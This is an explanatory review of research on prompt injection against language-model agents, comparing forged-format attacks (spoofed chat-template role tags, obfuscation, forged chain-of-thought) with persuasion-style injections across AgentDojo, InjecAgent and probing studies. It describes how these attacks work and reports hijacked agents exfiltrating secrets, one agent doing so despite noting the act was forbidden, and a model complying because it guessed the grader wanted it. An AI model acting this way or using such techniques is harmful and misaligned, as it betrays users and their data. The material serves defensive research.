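# Format-level and persuasion-level injection attacks on language model agents: which are more dangerous

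## What the two kinds of injection are, and what would make one more dangerous

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. An attacker writes text that the model will read while working, and the text makes the model do something that neither the developer nor the user asked for. The term dates from 2022. The attack matters more now because developers have connected models to inboxes, browsers and company files, so an attack can make a model send messages or delete files, as well as write text.

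Format-level injections either imitate the form of text that models have learned to trust, for instance with a forged marker that labels a stranger's words as the user's, or encode the words so that a filter cannot read them. Persuasion-level injections use ordinary prose to give the model a reason to comply, such as a claim that the sender holds some office, that the matter is urgent, or that the request serves a legitimate purpose. It matters which kind does more harm because the two call for different defences.

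### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that calls tools, such as email, a browser or a shell, to carry out a user's task. The developer writes a system prompt that sets out the rules and lists the tools, and the user then types a request. When the model replies with text in the form of a tool call, an ordinary program runs the call and appends the result to everything written so far. The model continues from this longer text, perhaps with another tool call, until it arrives at an answer.

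*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this going wrong in an email assistant. The user asks to see the latest message, and the assistant fetches it. After a harmless line about a meeting, the message contains an order to forward the whole inbox to the sender. The assistant has a tool for forwarding email, so it can obey.

A language model can obey a stranger's email because the email arrives in the same input as the model's legitimate instructions. The model takes in one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that this sequence contains the developer's rules, the user's question, the fetched web page and the model's own earlier reasoning.

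SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, and programmers have largely solved it. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by guaranteeing that the database never interprets the form's contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models allow no equivalent fix, because inside the model there is no distinction between data and instructions, "only ever 'next token'". He compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf, and calls it "inherently confusable". He advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, because there may never be a complete fix.

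### Chat templates, role tags and the instruction hierarchy

Developers use a chat template, a fixed layout that joins system, user, assistant and tool text into one sequence, with role tags to mark whose text follows. Ye and colleagues describe how a model should interpret each tag. A user tag means that the text comes from outside, may be hostile and needs a response. An assistant tag means that the model wrote the text itself and can build on it. Models that reason before they answer have another tag for their reasoning, which they should trust and act on. A tool tag means that the model may use the content to inform its answer but must never follow instructions in it. Layouts vary between models. For example, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss adds a developer role to the usual system, user and assistant, according to XTuner's *Chat Template Description*, a guide for people who train models.

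A tag is only another token, however, and has whatever force training gives it. Models can be trained to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system text outranks user text and tool output is treated as information rather than as commands. Wallace and colleagues, at OpenAI, proposed this training in April 2024. Their method separates low-ranking instructions that agree with higher ones from those that conflict. If a customer asks a developer's car sales bot to speak Spanish, the request agrees with the developer's instructions, and the bot should comply. To teach this, they cut compound requests into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as though it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as though it had never seen the low-ranking text. To simplify, they assumed that any instruction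 in a web page or tool result conflicts.

A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo trained this way resisted attacks much better, including types of attack absent from its training, but it also began to refuse some harmless requests. OpenAI has since reported that further training on similar tasks makes models more robust to injections in tool outputs. Its published rules for model behaviour now give every instruction an authority level, a system OpenAI calls the Chain of Command.

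The hierarchy also creates a weakness. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) observes that even ordinary training data teach a model to follow system and user text, because the model nearly always follows it in those data. The model then gives extra weight to any text with a privileged tag. Correct labelling therefore becomes a security requirement, since an attacker who can forge a tag could get that extra weight for their own text.

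### Indirect prompt injection

In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model. In an indirect injection, a third party plants text in material an agent reads, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. David C gives the example of a job applicant who never uses the recruiter's screening software but hides a line in a CV telling it to approve the application. Indirect injection is the main worry with agents because their work is largely reading what strangers have written.

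Damianakis and Psounis (2026) formalize this in *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection attacks. They write the model's input as *C* = ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩, where *s* is the system prompt, *u* is the user's message and *d* is the set of data segments (web pages, documents, tool results). A direct injection puts the attacker's text *x* into *u*, and an indirect one puts it into a segment of *d*. The model then produces a response *R*, and a judge decides whether *R* achieves the attacker's objective. Because the model's responses are partly random, the attacker wants to raise the probability that the judge decides the attack has succeeded. Experimenters estimate this probability with the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's request.

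An attacker can vary three aspects of the text *x* separately. The request is the action he wants the agent to take, such as "forward the inbox". The delivery is where he places the text and how he hides it from people. The third aspect is how he writes the text, which Damianakis and Psounis call its construction. Format-level and persuasion-level injections differ in construction, so the same request on the same web page can be written either way.

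An injection also differs from a jailbreak, though many tricks work for both. A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training to obtain content the model would otherwise refuse to produce. An injection overrides the instructions of a developer or user, and the forbidden act, such as forwarding an email, may be harmless in other circumstances.

### Sorting injections into format and persuasion

PIAtlas, a taxonomy by Damianakis and Psounis, gives a rule for classifying injections. It treats a model as making six decisions when it encounters an instruction: the model reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against other instructions, weighs the reasons given, judges the request within a situation, and chooses the form of its response. Each decision depends on a different part of the injected text, and each part corresponds to one class of attack. The rule is to find the shortest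 stretch of text that changes one of these parts and classify it by the part it changes, regardless of topic or vocabulary.

| PIAtlas class | Part of the text it changes | Typical forms | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Plain commands, orders to drop earlier instructions, emphasis | Neither |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Forged role tags, invented conversation turns, fake tool results | Format |
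| Obfuscation | Legibility to inspection | Encoded text, invisible characters, translation, rewording | Format |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Authority, urgency, pretexts, argument | Persuasion |
| Scenario framing | The situation | Role-play, simulations, fiction | Persuasion |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Required openings, bans on refusing | Neither |

The last column groups the classes more coarsely than Damianakis and Psounis do, and it fits some classes better than others. Social engineering and scenario framing are easy to group together. Damianakis and Psounis say that merging them would still make sense, though it would lose the distinction between a reason and a changed situation. Obfuscation fits less well because it includes ciphers, which are clearly a matter of form, but also synonyms and verse, which a reader might take for style. It belongs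 with format because it changes the words but keeps the reasons offered the same.

The baseline for both kinds is a plain command, an order with no forged formatting and no reason given. If an agent obeys plain commands half the time, a forged tag that also works half the time hasn't made the attack more effective.

Damianakis and Psounis checked 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that needed a seventh class. This is decent evidence that the six classes cover the attacks people have described so far, though it can't rule out a kind of attack that nobody has described yet.

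Some cases are hard to classify as format-level or persuasion-level. An attacker who claims in prose to be the system administrator is using persuasion, but if he makes the claim by putting a forged system tag in front of his order, the attack is format-level. A tag that presents a message as a notice to the model is also format-level, even if the message inside is ordinary prose. Asserting that the model agreed earlier is persuasion, while fabricating a turn of conversation in which it appears to agree is a format-level attack.

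Hidden text can be a matter of either delivery or format. An attacker can put an instruction in a comment in a web page's code, where people viewing the page won't see it. This is delivery, because the wording that reaches the model is unchanged. Invisible Unicode characters that reach the model's input count as format, because they change the characters of the instruction itself.

Forged reasoning is the hardest case to classify. The attacker plants text that imitates the model's private reasoning, so the model may mistake the attacker's conclusion for its own. PIAtlas classes this as a fabricated conversation turn, and therefore as format. But the forged text usually also argues for complying, and the same argument in the attacker's own voice would count as persuasion. Ordering the model to reason its way to a given conclusion would be output coercion, which is neither kind. Because forged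 reasoning usually combines format with argument, an experiment has to vary the style and the argument separately to show which of them made the attack succeed.

"Social engineering" can be a misleading term because sources use it differently. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, a page for the general public, defines all prompt injection as "a type of social engineering attack specific to conversational AI", so the term covers any deception of a model, including forged tool results. PIAtlas uses it much more narrowly. A vendor's statement that its models face "social engineering" is therefore not evidence that persuasion is the more common kind of injection.

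Most real attacks combine classes. The median template in the benchmarks that Damianakis and Psounis labelled uses two, and the publicly disclosed incidents they examined use up to three. One well-known template comes from AgentDojo, a test suite from ETH Zurich in which agents do simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. The template combines persuasion, in prose that impersonates the user, with format, in a tag that marks the message as a notice to the model. When an agent follows the injected instructions, either part or both could be responsible, and finding out which requires an experiment that changes one part and holds the rest fixed.

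### What "dangerous" means

A kind of injection can be dangerous because attackers try it often, it succeeds often, each success does a lot of damage, or it gets past defences. Researchers measure these four things with different methods.

Collections of test attacks are a poor measure of how often attackers try each kind of injection. Damianakis and Psounis warn that the frequency of a class in public datasets reflects what the datasets' makers chose to generate. Scans of the web and of live traffic give a closer estimate.

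The attack success rate measures how often a kind of injection succeeds, but a single figure can hide how much the rate varies between cases and with the number of attempts. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 study by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports both single and repeated attempts. It tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has long been superseded, so the numbers are of interest only for the method. Across five malicious tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on a single attempt. When the testers made 25 attempts at each, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one in 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so the agent must have resisted fairly consistently in some cases and failed easily in others. The higher figure is the relevant one for an attacker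 who can easily send the same email many times.

Damage depends mainly on what the attacker requests and which tools the agent can use. CAISI compared tasks ranging from sending an innocuous email to running a malicious program on the user's computer, and success rates varied widely. Running the malicious program was highly consequential, and it often succeeded. David C says the most an attacker can do is what they could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Neither point is about how the attacker writes the text, so one kind of injection can do more damage per success than the other only if attackers use it for more harmful requests, or if it gets agents to accept requests they would refuse in the other form.

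Survival against defences is the hardest quantity to measure because attackers can observe how a defence responds and revise their attacks. These revised attacks, called adaptive attacks, can quickly overturn a reassuring result. The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded against the same Claude model 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks aimed at that model, using one set of tasks to write them and another to test them, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. The attacks also worked in three simulated environments they were not designed for. A defence tested only against old attacks may therefore fail to recognise new ones.

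The four quantities multiply:

expected harm = attempts × success rate × share of successes that survive the defence × damage per success

Suppose there are two kinds of injection, A and B, with the following numbers, all of them invented.

| Invented example | Kind A | Kind B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per month | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Success rate on an undefended agent | 30% | 5% |
| Damage per success | $200 | $1,000 |
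| Monthly harm, undefended | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Share of successes that survive the defence | 10% | 60% |
| Monthly harm, defended | $6,000 | $60,000 |

Kind A succeeds six times as often as B, but B does more harm on the undefended agent and ten times as much harm as A once the defence is in place. Ranking the two by success rate would wrongly make A the more dangerous.

The ranking can also change with the agent's defences and with how attackers adapt to them. If each success causes $200 of damage for both kinds, A does more harm on an undefended agent ($60,000 against $20,000), while B does more on a defended one ($12,000 against $6,000). If attackers then revise A until 70% of its successes survive the defence, its harm on the defended agent rises to $42,000, again well above B's.

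## How models decide who is speaking: evidence from inside the model

An agent that obeys an injection may have mistaken the attacker's text for the user's, or it may have correctly identified the text as coming from a web page and followed it anyway. Both mistakes produce the same behavior, so Ye and colleagues looked inside the models to tell them apart. They concluded that injections work because of the first mistake, which they call role confusion. On their account, a model infers who wrote a text largely from how the text sounds, so text that imitates a trusted role gets that role's authority.

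Ye and colleagues similarly distinguish two reasons an agent may ignore a planted command. It may detect that the command is in a tool result, or the command may resemble attacks from its training. The first kind of resistance should work against any wording, while the second fails when an attacker uses wording unlike those attacks. Ye and colleagues think current models rely mostly on the second.

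### Reading a role from a model's activations

As a model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these lists. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the totals into probabilities. For a token with hidden state *h*, the probability of role *r* is

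P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₖ exp(*w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ)

where training sets the weights *w* and offset *b* for each role, and the sum runs over all the roles. A probe can only weigh and add. If it identifies roles accurately, the information was probably already in the hidden state in a fairly accessible form.

To train the probe, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped every passage in the tags of five roles in turn: system, user, assistant, reasoning and tool. The five copies had identical words, so the probe could learn only what the tags did to the hidden states. In ordinary conversations, text with a user tag also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them could score well by learning either the tag or the style. The researchers left out the hidden states of the tags themselves and added filler text so that the probe couldn't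 infer the role from position. They call the probe's probability for the user role "Userness" and for the reasoning role "CoTness", after chain of thought, the usual name for a model's written reasoning.

The first test of the probes used a short conversation about growing tomatoes and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness. With all the tags removed, it still averaged 83%. With the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, it averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness. The probes had been trained only to detect tags, yet they responded to style, which suggests that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in much the same way.

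A second test more closely resembled an agent reading a malicious web page. The researchers put the users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags and measured four open-weight models.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
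| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness (an average probability over tokens) was 76–88% in tool tags, only 3 to 12 points below its level in the correct tags. This pattern held from the early layers to the late ones. If the tags had governed how the models represented the text, Userness in tool tags would have been close to zero.

Position in the input, like style, can outweigh a tag. In gpt-oss-20b, text near the start of the input registered as system text whether or not it had a system tag. When a correctly tagged system prompt was inserted 100 tokens in, it registered at only about 5%. An attacker who controls one web page usually can't choose where it appears in the input, so position is less useful to them than style.

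### Forged reasoning and the two ablations

To test whether this confusion changes behaviour, Ye and colleagues designed an attack called CoT Forgery. It gives the model forged reasoning for why the request is allowed, which the model may trust as its own.

The first test used forged reasoning as a jailbreak in ordinary chat, with 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and six OpenAI models from 2025. The requests succeeded 0–4% of the time on their own or with standard jailbreaks. With forged reasoning, success rose above 80% on three models and to 17–52% on the GPT-5 family, for an average of about 60%.

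The agent test put the same kind of forgery in a web page. An agent with shell access had to summarise a Wikipedia page that contained a hidden command to send a file of secrets to an outside server. In 100 attempts per model, the command alone succeeded 0–2% of the time on most models and 26% on gpt-oss-20b. With forged reasoning beside it, the command succeeded 56–70% of the time on every model. In one transcript, the user warned the agent about malicious commands in the page, and the agent noted that uploading secrets was not allowed, but it then adopted the forged conclusion and sent the file.

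Ye and colleagues separated the style of the forged reasoning from its argument with two ablations, experiments that change or remove one component and leave the rest alone.

The first test kept the reasoning style but based the case for complying on an irrelevant condition, such as the colour of the user's shirt. These absurd justifications succeeded about as often as plausible ones (60% and 63%, respectively). If the models had been weighing the reasons, the absurd ones should have done much worse.

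In the second experiment, another language model rewrote each forgery in normal prose, with instructions to preserve the content. Success fell from 61% to 10%, with sharp drops on all six models. CoTness, as measured by the probes, also fell. On gpt-oss-20b, the forged passages had averaged 79% CoTness, higher than the model's genuine reasoning at 68%, and the rewritten ones averaged 29%. Sentence structure mattered most on that model. Changing it alone cut success to 26%, compared with 42% for characteristic words and 58% for pronouns.

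These two results are the paper's best evidence that form mattered more than argument in this attack. The quality of the reasons made almost no difference, and rewriting the same reasons in another voice removed most of their effect. The argument may still have contributed something, since the rewritten forgeries succeeded 10% of the time against a baseline of 0–4%. Every forgery, however absurd, concluded that the model should comply. The researchers didn't test reasoning-style text that made no case for complying, so the experiments don't show that the attack would work without an argument.

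Both ablations were also chat tests, in which the attacker was the user and wanted forbidden content, so the 61% and 10% are not success rates for hijacking agents. The agent test shows that forged reasoning works on agents too, but it compared a command alone with a command plus a forgery, so it can't separate the effect of the forgery's style from that of its argument.

The ablations also make format harder to distinguish from persuasion, because the form that worked was a writing style, with no forged tag or encoding. Software that strips suspicious markers from a web page would leave it untouched, and a human reader might see only some oddly clipped prose. A defender who expects format-level injections to look like code or markup will therefore miss it. The ablations still support PIAtlas's choice to class forged reasoning as format, because the forgery succeeds by passing as the model's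 own words.

### From role confusion to obedience

Most injections against agents imitate the user rather than the model's reasoning. Users have no uniform style that a researcher could remove, so Ye and colleagues instead wrote 212 templates to wrap around a fixed command. Some named the speaker in plain words, others used the chat formatting of other models or variations on it, and 30 served as controls with no indication of role. They then ran 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b and measured the Userness of the command but not of the wrapping.

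Attack success rose from 2% in the group of attempts with the lowest Userness to 70% in the highest group. Templates that declared a user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness. The probe's Userness score still predicted success in a logistic regression that controlled for the declared role. Its coefficient was 6.01, so a rise of 10 percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

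Plain-language declarations don't fit neatly into the division between format-level and persuasion-level attacks. They count as persuasion under the rule in PIAtlas, but they shifted the model's internal representation of the command towards the user role much as forged chat formatting did. Some appeals to authority may therefore work the same way as a forged tag. The experiment doesn't extend to urgency, pretexts or role-play, which don't necessarily involve pretending that someone else is speaking.

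It is less clear that role confusion causes the obedience, because Userness could be a symptom of whatever does cause it. Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer, reproduced the main results on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful prompts and a single consumer graphics card. He then tried to settle the question by changing the model's hidden states without changing the text.

He first tried steering, which adds a chosen direction to the hidden states. Steering along the probe's reasoning direction changed the probe's reading but barely changed the attack's success rate. In a control, steering along a direction built specifically to separate successful attacks from refused ones barely changed the success rate either, so the method may have been too weak for the first result to count against Ye and colleagues. He then tried patching, which replaces hidden states from one run with those from another.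 Putting the states of the rewritten text into a run with the original forgery cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size reduced it just as much.

Mogford leans towards the symptom explanation for two other reasons. About 95% of the internal difference between the original and rewritten forgeries lay outside the directions the probe uses, and the probe stopped predicting success once he held style fixed. He considers the question unresolved, which seems right for an experiment this small.

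Charles Ye, commenting on LessWrong as charlescye, agreed that the probe's directions measure role confusion but don't provide a way to change it. He had also tried steering, but his promising early results were not robust. His causal argument rests on the template experiment, in which the command stays the same and only the text around it changes. He compares this to an instrumental variable in economics. Any hidden cause of both Userness and obedience would have to respond to genuine role tags and to false declarations of role, and also influence compliance. He argues that anything that does all three is either the perceived role or a component of it.

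The argument is good, but it assumes that the wrapper affects obedience only through the perceived role. A wrapper might also make a command look more like quoted material, or more like an attack the model has seen in training, and either could change compliance without changing the perceived role. Ye concedes that the causal claim is weaker for forged reasoning than for commands that pass as the user's, because rewriting a passage changes many things at once.

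Two studies of other models also found that a signal can be easy to read and hard to use. Yu, Xing and colleagues (*Readable Before Actionable*, 2026) used probes to test whether a model's hidden states distinguish a command it should carry out from the same command quoted as material to summarise. Even when they reversed the link between role and quotation marks, so that formatting pointed to the wrong answer, the probes reached an AUROC of about 0.92 on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

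In a simple choice between two tools, changing Qwen's hidden states along this role direction in the later layers flipped 82–98% of decisions. But on AgentDojo's messaging tasks, editing along the same direction left the attack success rate near its original 34.6%. A different direction, computed by comparing hijacked runs with runs where the attack failed, lowered the rate to 21.2%. So in these small, older models, what separates a successful injection from a failed one isn't just the general distinction between instructions and data.

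Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found a similar gap when system and user instructions conflicted, with no injection involved. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction in only 10% of conflicts, yet a probe predicted which side would win with 97% accuracy. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the wording style reached 80%. On a smaller set of conflicts, steering along an average of several probe directions raised compliance with the system instruction from 13% to 53%, while steering along the direction that best separated the outcomes raised it only to 16%. Mogford's failed steering is therefore weak evidence against role confusion, since an accurate probe often gives a poor steering direction.

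Misperceiving the source can't explain every successful injection. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites work by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, which examined 634 turns where a probe showed that the model had registered an injection. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still failed to act defensively. These failures look more like the second mistake, in which the model has some idea of what the text is and follows it anyway.

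### Tags still matter

Ye and colleagues' probes show that style can override a genuine tag, but later experiments show that models do not ignore tags.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) separates content cues, which are the style and meaning of a message, from structural cues, which are the markers around it. The researchers showed models a conversation and asked whether a message containing a certain snippet was a tool result. One version used misleading content without false markers. The other put false markers around messages of random web text, which gives no hint of the speaker. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but false structure did. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite tendency, and Qwen3.5-27B was completely fooled by both. Fine-tuning Qwen to resist one kind of cue gave little or no protection against the other, which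 suggests that the model uses at least two separate methods to work out who is speaking.

Edelman and colleagues combined the cues in an attack on AgentDojo's office tasks. They compared how often each model carried out a malicious request when it came from the real user and when it was injected through a tool result. GPT-5.4 complied 49.8% of the time for the user and 47.8% for the injection, and Claude Opus 5 complied 28.6% and 29.7% of the time, respectively. Across six models, the injection was 63% to 104% as effective as the user's request. The test favoured the attacker because its tools passed the injected text along unchanged, whereas some real tools would alter some characters.

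The strongest evidence that models use tags to decide who is speaking comes from Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*. Most chat templates mark the boundaries between turns with reserved tokens, which are special entries in the model's vocabulary. When an attacker forges such a marker in a tool result, as in the ChatInject attack, the software that runs the model determines whether the marker arrives as the real reserved token or as ordinary text. Zhan and colleagues compared the two cases using identical visible text. In three of four families of open-weight models, attack success was 39 to 66 percentage points lower when the marker arrived as ordinary text. In the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the difference was 8 points, because the model could still recognise the forged turn from its wording when it reasoned. With its reasoning suppressed, the difference grew to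 50 points.

The results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Ye and colleagues put user-style text inside one genuine tool tag and found that the style outweighed the tag. Zhan and colleagues' attacker adds new markers next to the instruction, and these can reach the model as the same tokens it learned to associate with a change of speaker. A forged tag beside the instruction may therefore be a strong cue even if a genuine tag some distance away is a weak one.

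An informal test posted on LessWrong found similar results. Dave Fisher ran about 5,000 injection attempts on 42 models and measured only their behaviour. Claude Opus 5 ignored a plain command in a tool result in all six trials, but obeyed the same command in all six when it arrived as a real user turn. Forged turn boundaries inside the tool result raised its failure rate to as much as 83%, while the same wording without them left the rate at zero. Tone did not seem to matter. When Fisher kept the request the same, calm versions succeeded 34% of the time and insistent versions 38.5% across 16 models.

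These numbers are rough because each condition had only six trials, and Fisher found and corrected four errors in his scoring and design. Some models also recognized that they were being tested. Qwen3.5 flagged the injection in 62 of 86 trials but still complied 39 times, in some cases reasoning that the grader wanted it to. Its compliance may reflect the test more than how well the model understands roles.

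Ye and colleagues' evidence is narrower than their conclusion. They probed four open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, much smaller than the largest commercial systems. A linear probe works only if a role corresponds to a direction in the hidden states, and would miss a more complicated representation. Their ablations test only one family of attack, forged reasoning, and their 2% to 70% result comes from gpt-oss-20b alone. Newer models may also behave differently. Ye suspects that heavy training against attacks makes models rely less on their own reasoning, which would make forged reasoning less effective but could also make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it will do.

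### Role signals as detectors

If a model represents part of a web page as the user's words, software that tracks the text's actual source could detect the mismatch before the agent acts. Ye and colleagues left this as an open question, and two October 2026 studies examined it.

Gupta and Tembey compared five internal signals on two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless controls for each model and scored successful and unsuccessful attacks separately. Their version of the role probe measured how much the planted text resembled system text, so it doesn't directly test Userness.

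| Signal (AUROC against harmless text) | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe, adapted | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| PIShield | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention shifts from the user's task to the planted text. PIShield, a probe trained to tell inputs with injections from clean ones, did best on the attacks that failed. This may be because obvious injections are easy for the detector to spot and for the model to refuse. The role probe did better on the attacks that succeeded, as the theory of role confusion predicts, but Attention Tracker beat it on both models. The researchers replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions and used one fixed layout for every prompt, so the scores may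 not carry over to ordinary traffic.

Edelman and colleagues got much better results by changing how they trained their probes. They used whole artificial conversations filled with random tokens, whereas Ye and colleagues had used single passages. The new probes separated clean text from role-spoofing attacks almost perfectly, including types of attack not used in training. They also beat the best of more than 100 versions of the earlier design with at most 1% false alarms. But the probes respond only when the model mistakes one speaker for another, so they can't detect an injection that doesn't disguise its source and relies on persuading the agent to comply.

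## Experiments that change an injection's format

Role probes can show that a forged tag changes how a model represents a piece of text, but not how often this leads to a hijacked agent or whether a good argument would have worked just as well. To find out, researchers keep the attacker's request the same and change how the injection presents it. Most use one of two 2024 test suites, AgentDojo or InjecAgent.

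In AgentDojo, an agent uses working tools and simulated accounts to carry out a complete task for a user. The experimenter puts the attacker's text in something the agent will read during the task. In one case, the attacker wants the agent to forward a security code from the user's email to a stranger and then delete the email. The attack counts as a success only if the agent's tool calls achieve the attacker's goal in the simulated accounts. Researchers usually also report utility, the share of users' own tasks that the agent completes.

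InjecAgent is simpler. The experimenter gives the agent a user's request and a ready-made tool result containing the attacker's instruction, then checks whether the agent calls the tool the attacker wanted. Some cases involve direct harm, and others the theft of the user's data. Success rates on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable, because a wrong tool call is easier to provoke than a completed attack in a long task.

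### Forged templates against persuasive dialogue

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) came close to comparing format and persuasion directly. They wrote four versions of each injection and tested them on six open-weight models.

The simplest version of the injection was a command with a prefix telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. The forged version used the same words but put the prefix in system tags and the command in user tags, both copied from the target model's chat template. For the persuasive version, GPT-4.1 wrote a seven-turn conversation between a user and an assistant that makes the request seem necessary, breaks it into harmless-looking steps and has the assistant agree to carry it out. This version labelled the speakers in plain words, like a transcript. The last version put the same conversation in forged role tags.

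| Attack success on AgentDojo | Plain command | Forged format | Persuasive dialogue | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 17.5% | 54.8% | 60.9% | 80.5% |
| GPT-oss | 0.3% | 51.4% | 3.6% | 55.5% |
| Llama-4 | 1.0% | 17.2% | 1.8% | 11.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 20.3% | 17.5% | 48.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 5.9% | 29.3% | 12.3% | 13.9% |
| Grok-2 | 6.1% | 19.3% | 23.7% | 24.7% |
| **Average, AgentDojo** | 5.2% | 32.1% | 20.0% | 39.0% |
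| **Average, InjecAgent** | 15.1% | 45.9% | 7.7% | 52.3% |

The averages show how much each factor adds, with and without the other.

| Change in attack success (percentage points) | AgentDojo | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Forged format, added to a plain command | +26.9 | +30.8 |
| Forged format, added to a persuasive dialogue | +19.0 | +44.6 |
| Persuasion, added to a plain command | +14.8 | −7.4 |
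| Persuasion, added to a forged format | +6.9 | +6.4 |

On AgentDojo, forged format raises attack success by about 23 points on average and persuasion by about 11. The two partly substitute for each other, since combining them gives 39.0% success, less than the 46.8% predicted by adding their separate effects. On InjecAgent, forged format adds about 38 points on average. Persuasion adds nothing overall; it lowers the success of a plain command and slightly raises the success of a forged one.

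Most of the drop on InjecAgent comes from Llama-4, which followed the plain command 50.1% of the time and the persuasive transcript only 16.6%. Persuasion is unnecessary for a model that already follows a plain command half the time, and the longer text may only obscure the instruction.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Forged format beat persuasion on all six models on InjecAgent, but on AgentDojo persuasion succeeded more often on Qwen-3 (60.9% versus 54.8%) and Grok-2 (23.7% versus 19.3%). On GPT-oss, by contrast, forged tags raised the attack success rate from almost zero to about half, while the persuasive dialogue barely affected it. Adding the dialogue to forged tags could also lower the success rate, as on Kimi-K2, where it fell from 29.3% to 13.9%.

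Chang and colleagues attribute Grok-2's small response to forged tags to its chat template, which has no strong markers between speakers. The templates for Qwen-3 and GLM-4.5 have short, explicit markers, and forging them had a larger effect. If this explanation is right, attackers gain more from forging a template's markers when those markers distinguish the roles more clearly.

The experiment measures the effect of format better than the effect of persuasion. The plain and forged commands contain the same words, so the tags are the only difference. The persuasive version changes the wording, length and structure together. It is also an invented conversation, which PIAtlas would class as format even without forged tags. The success rate of ordinary persuasive prose could therefore be higher or lower than 20.0%. The plain command may not be a neutral baseline either, since models may have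 learned to distrust orders to ignore earlier instructions.

A further test helps rule out that the forged tags worked just by making the text look unusual. The researchers replaced letters in the tags with lookalike characters from other alphabets. The text looks nearly the same to a person, but the models receive different tokens. On Qwen-3, success fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same rate as for the plain command. It also fell to or near the plain rate on GPT-oss (0.3%) and Llama-4 (1.5%), so the attack depended on the models recognising the tags.

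Forged tags also disrupted the user's own task more than the other attacks did. Averaged over the six models, agents completed 63% of AgentDojo tasks with no attack, 46% with the plain command, 48% with the persuasive dialogue and 33% with forged tags. On Qwen-3, the agent completed 52% of users' tasks under persuasion and 28% under forged tags, even though persuasion succeeded slightly more often, so the attacks' success rates don't fully explain the difference. A user who gets the result they asked for has less reason to check what else the agent did, so persuasion may be harder to notice.

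The attack was usually stronger when it also forged the template's markers for reasoning and tool calls. On GLM-4.5, adding a forged tool call to the forged tags raised the attack's success rate on AgentDojo from 20.3% to 36.0%. GPT-oss was an exception, with the rate falling slightly from 51.4% to 47.4%.

### Why the target's own template matters

Forging role tags helps an attacker mainly when the tags match the target model's own template. Chang and colleagues attacked each of the six models with the other five models' templates. On AgentDojo, average success fell from about 32% with the model's own template to 8.7% with another model's, only slightly above the 5.2% for a plain command. On InjecAgent, it fell from about 46% to 10.8%, below the 15.1% for a plain command.

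An injection that uses another model's template works better when that template resembles the target model's own. The researchers measured resemblance by running each template through a model and comparing the resulting hidden states. By this measure, Qwen-3 and Kimi-K2 have similar templates. Injections using Kimi-K2's template succeeded against Qwen-3 47.0% of the time, compared with 15.4% for those using GLM-4.5's.

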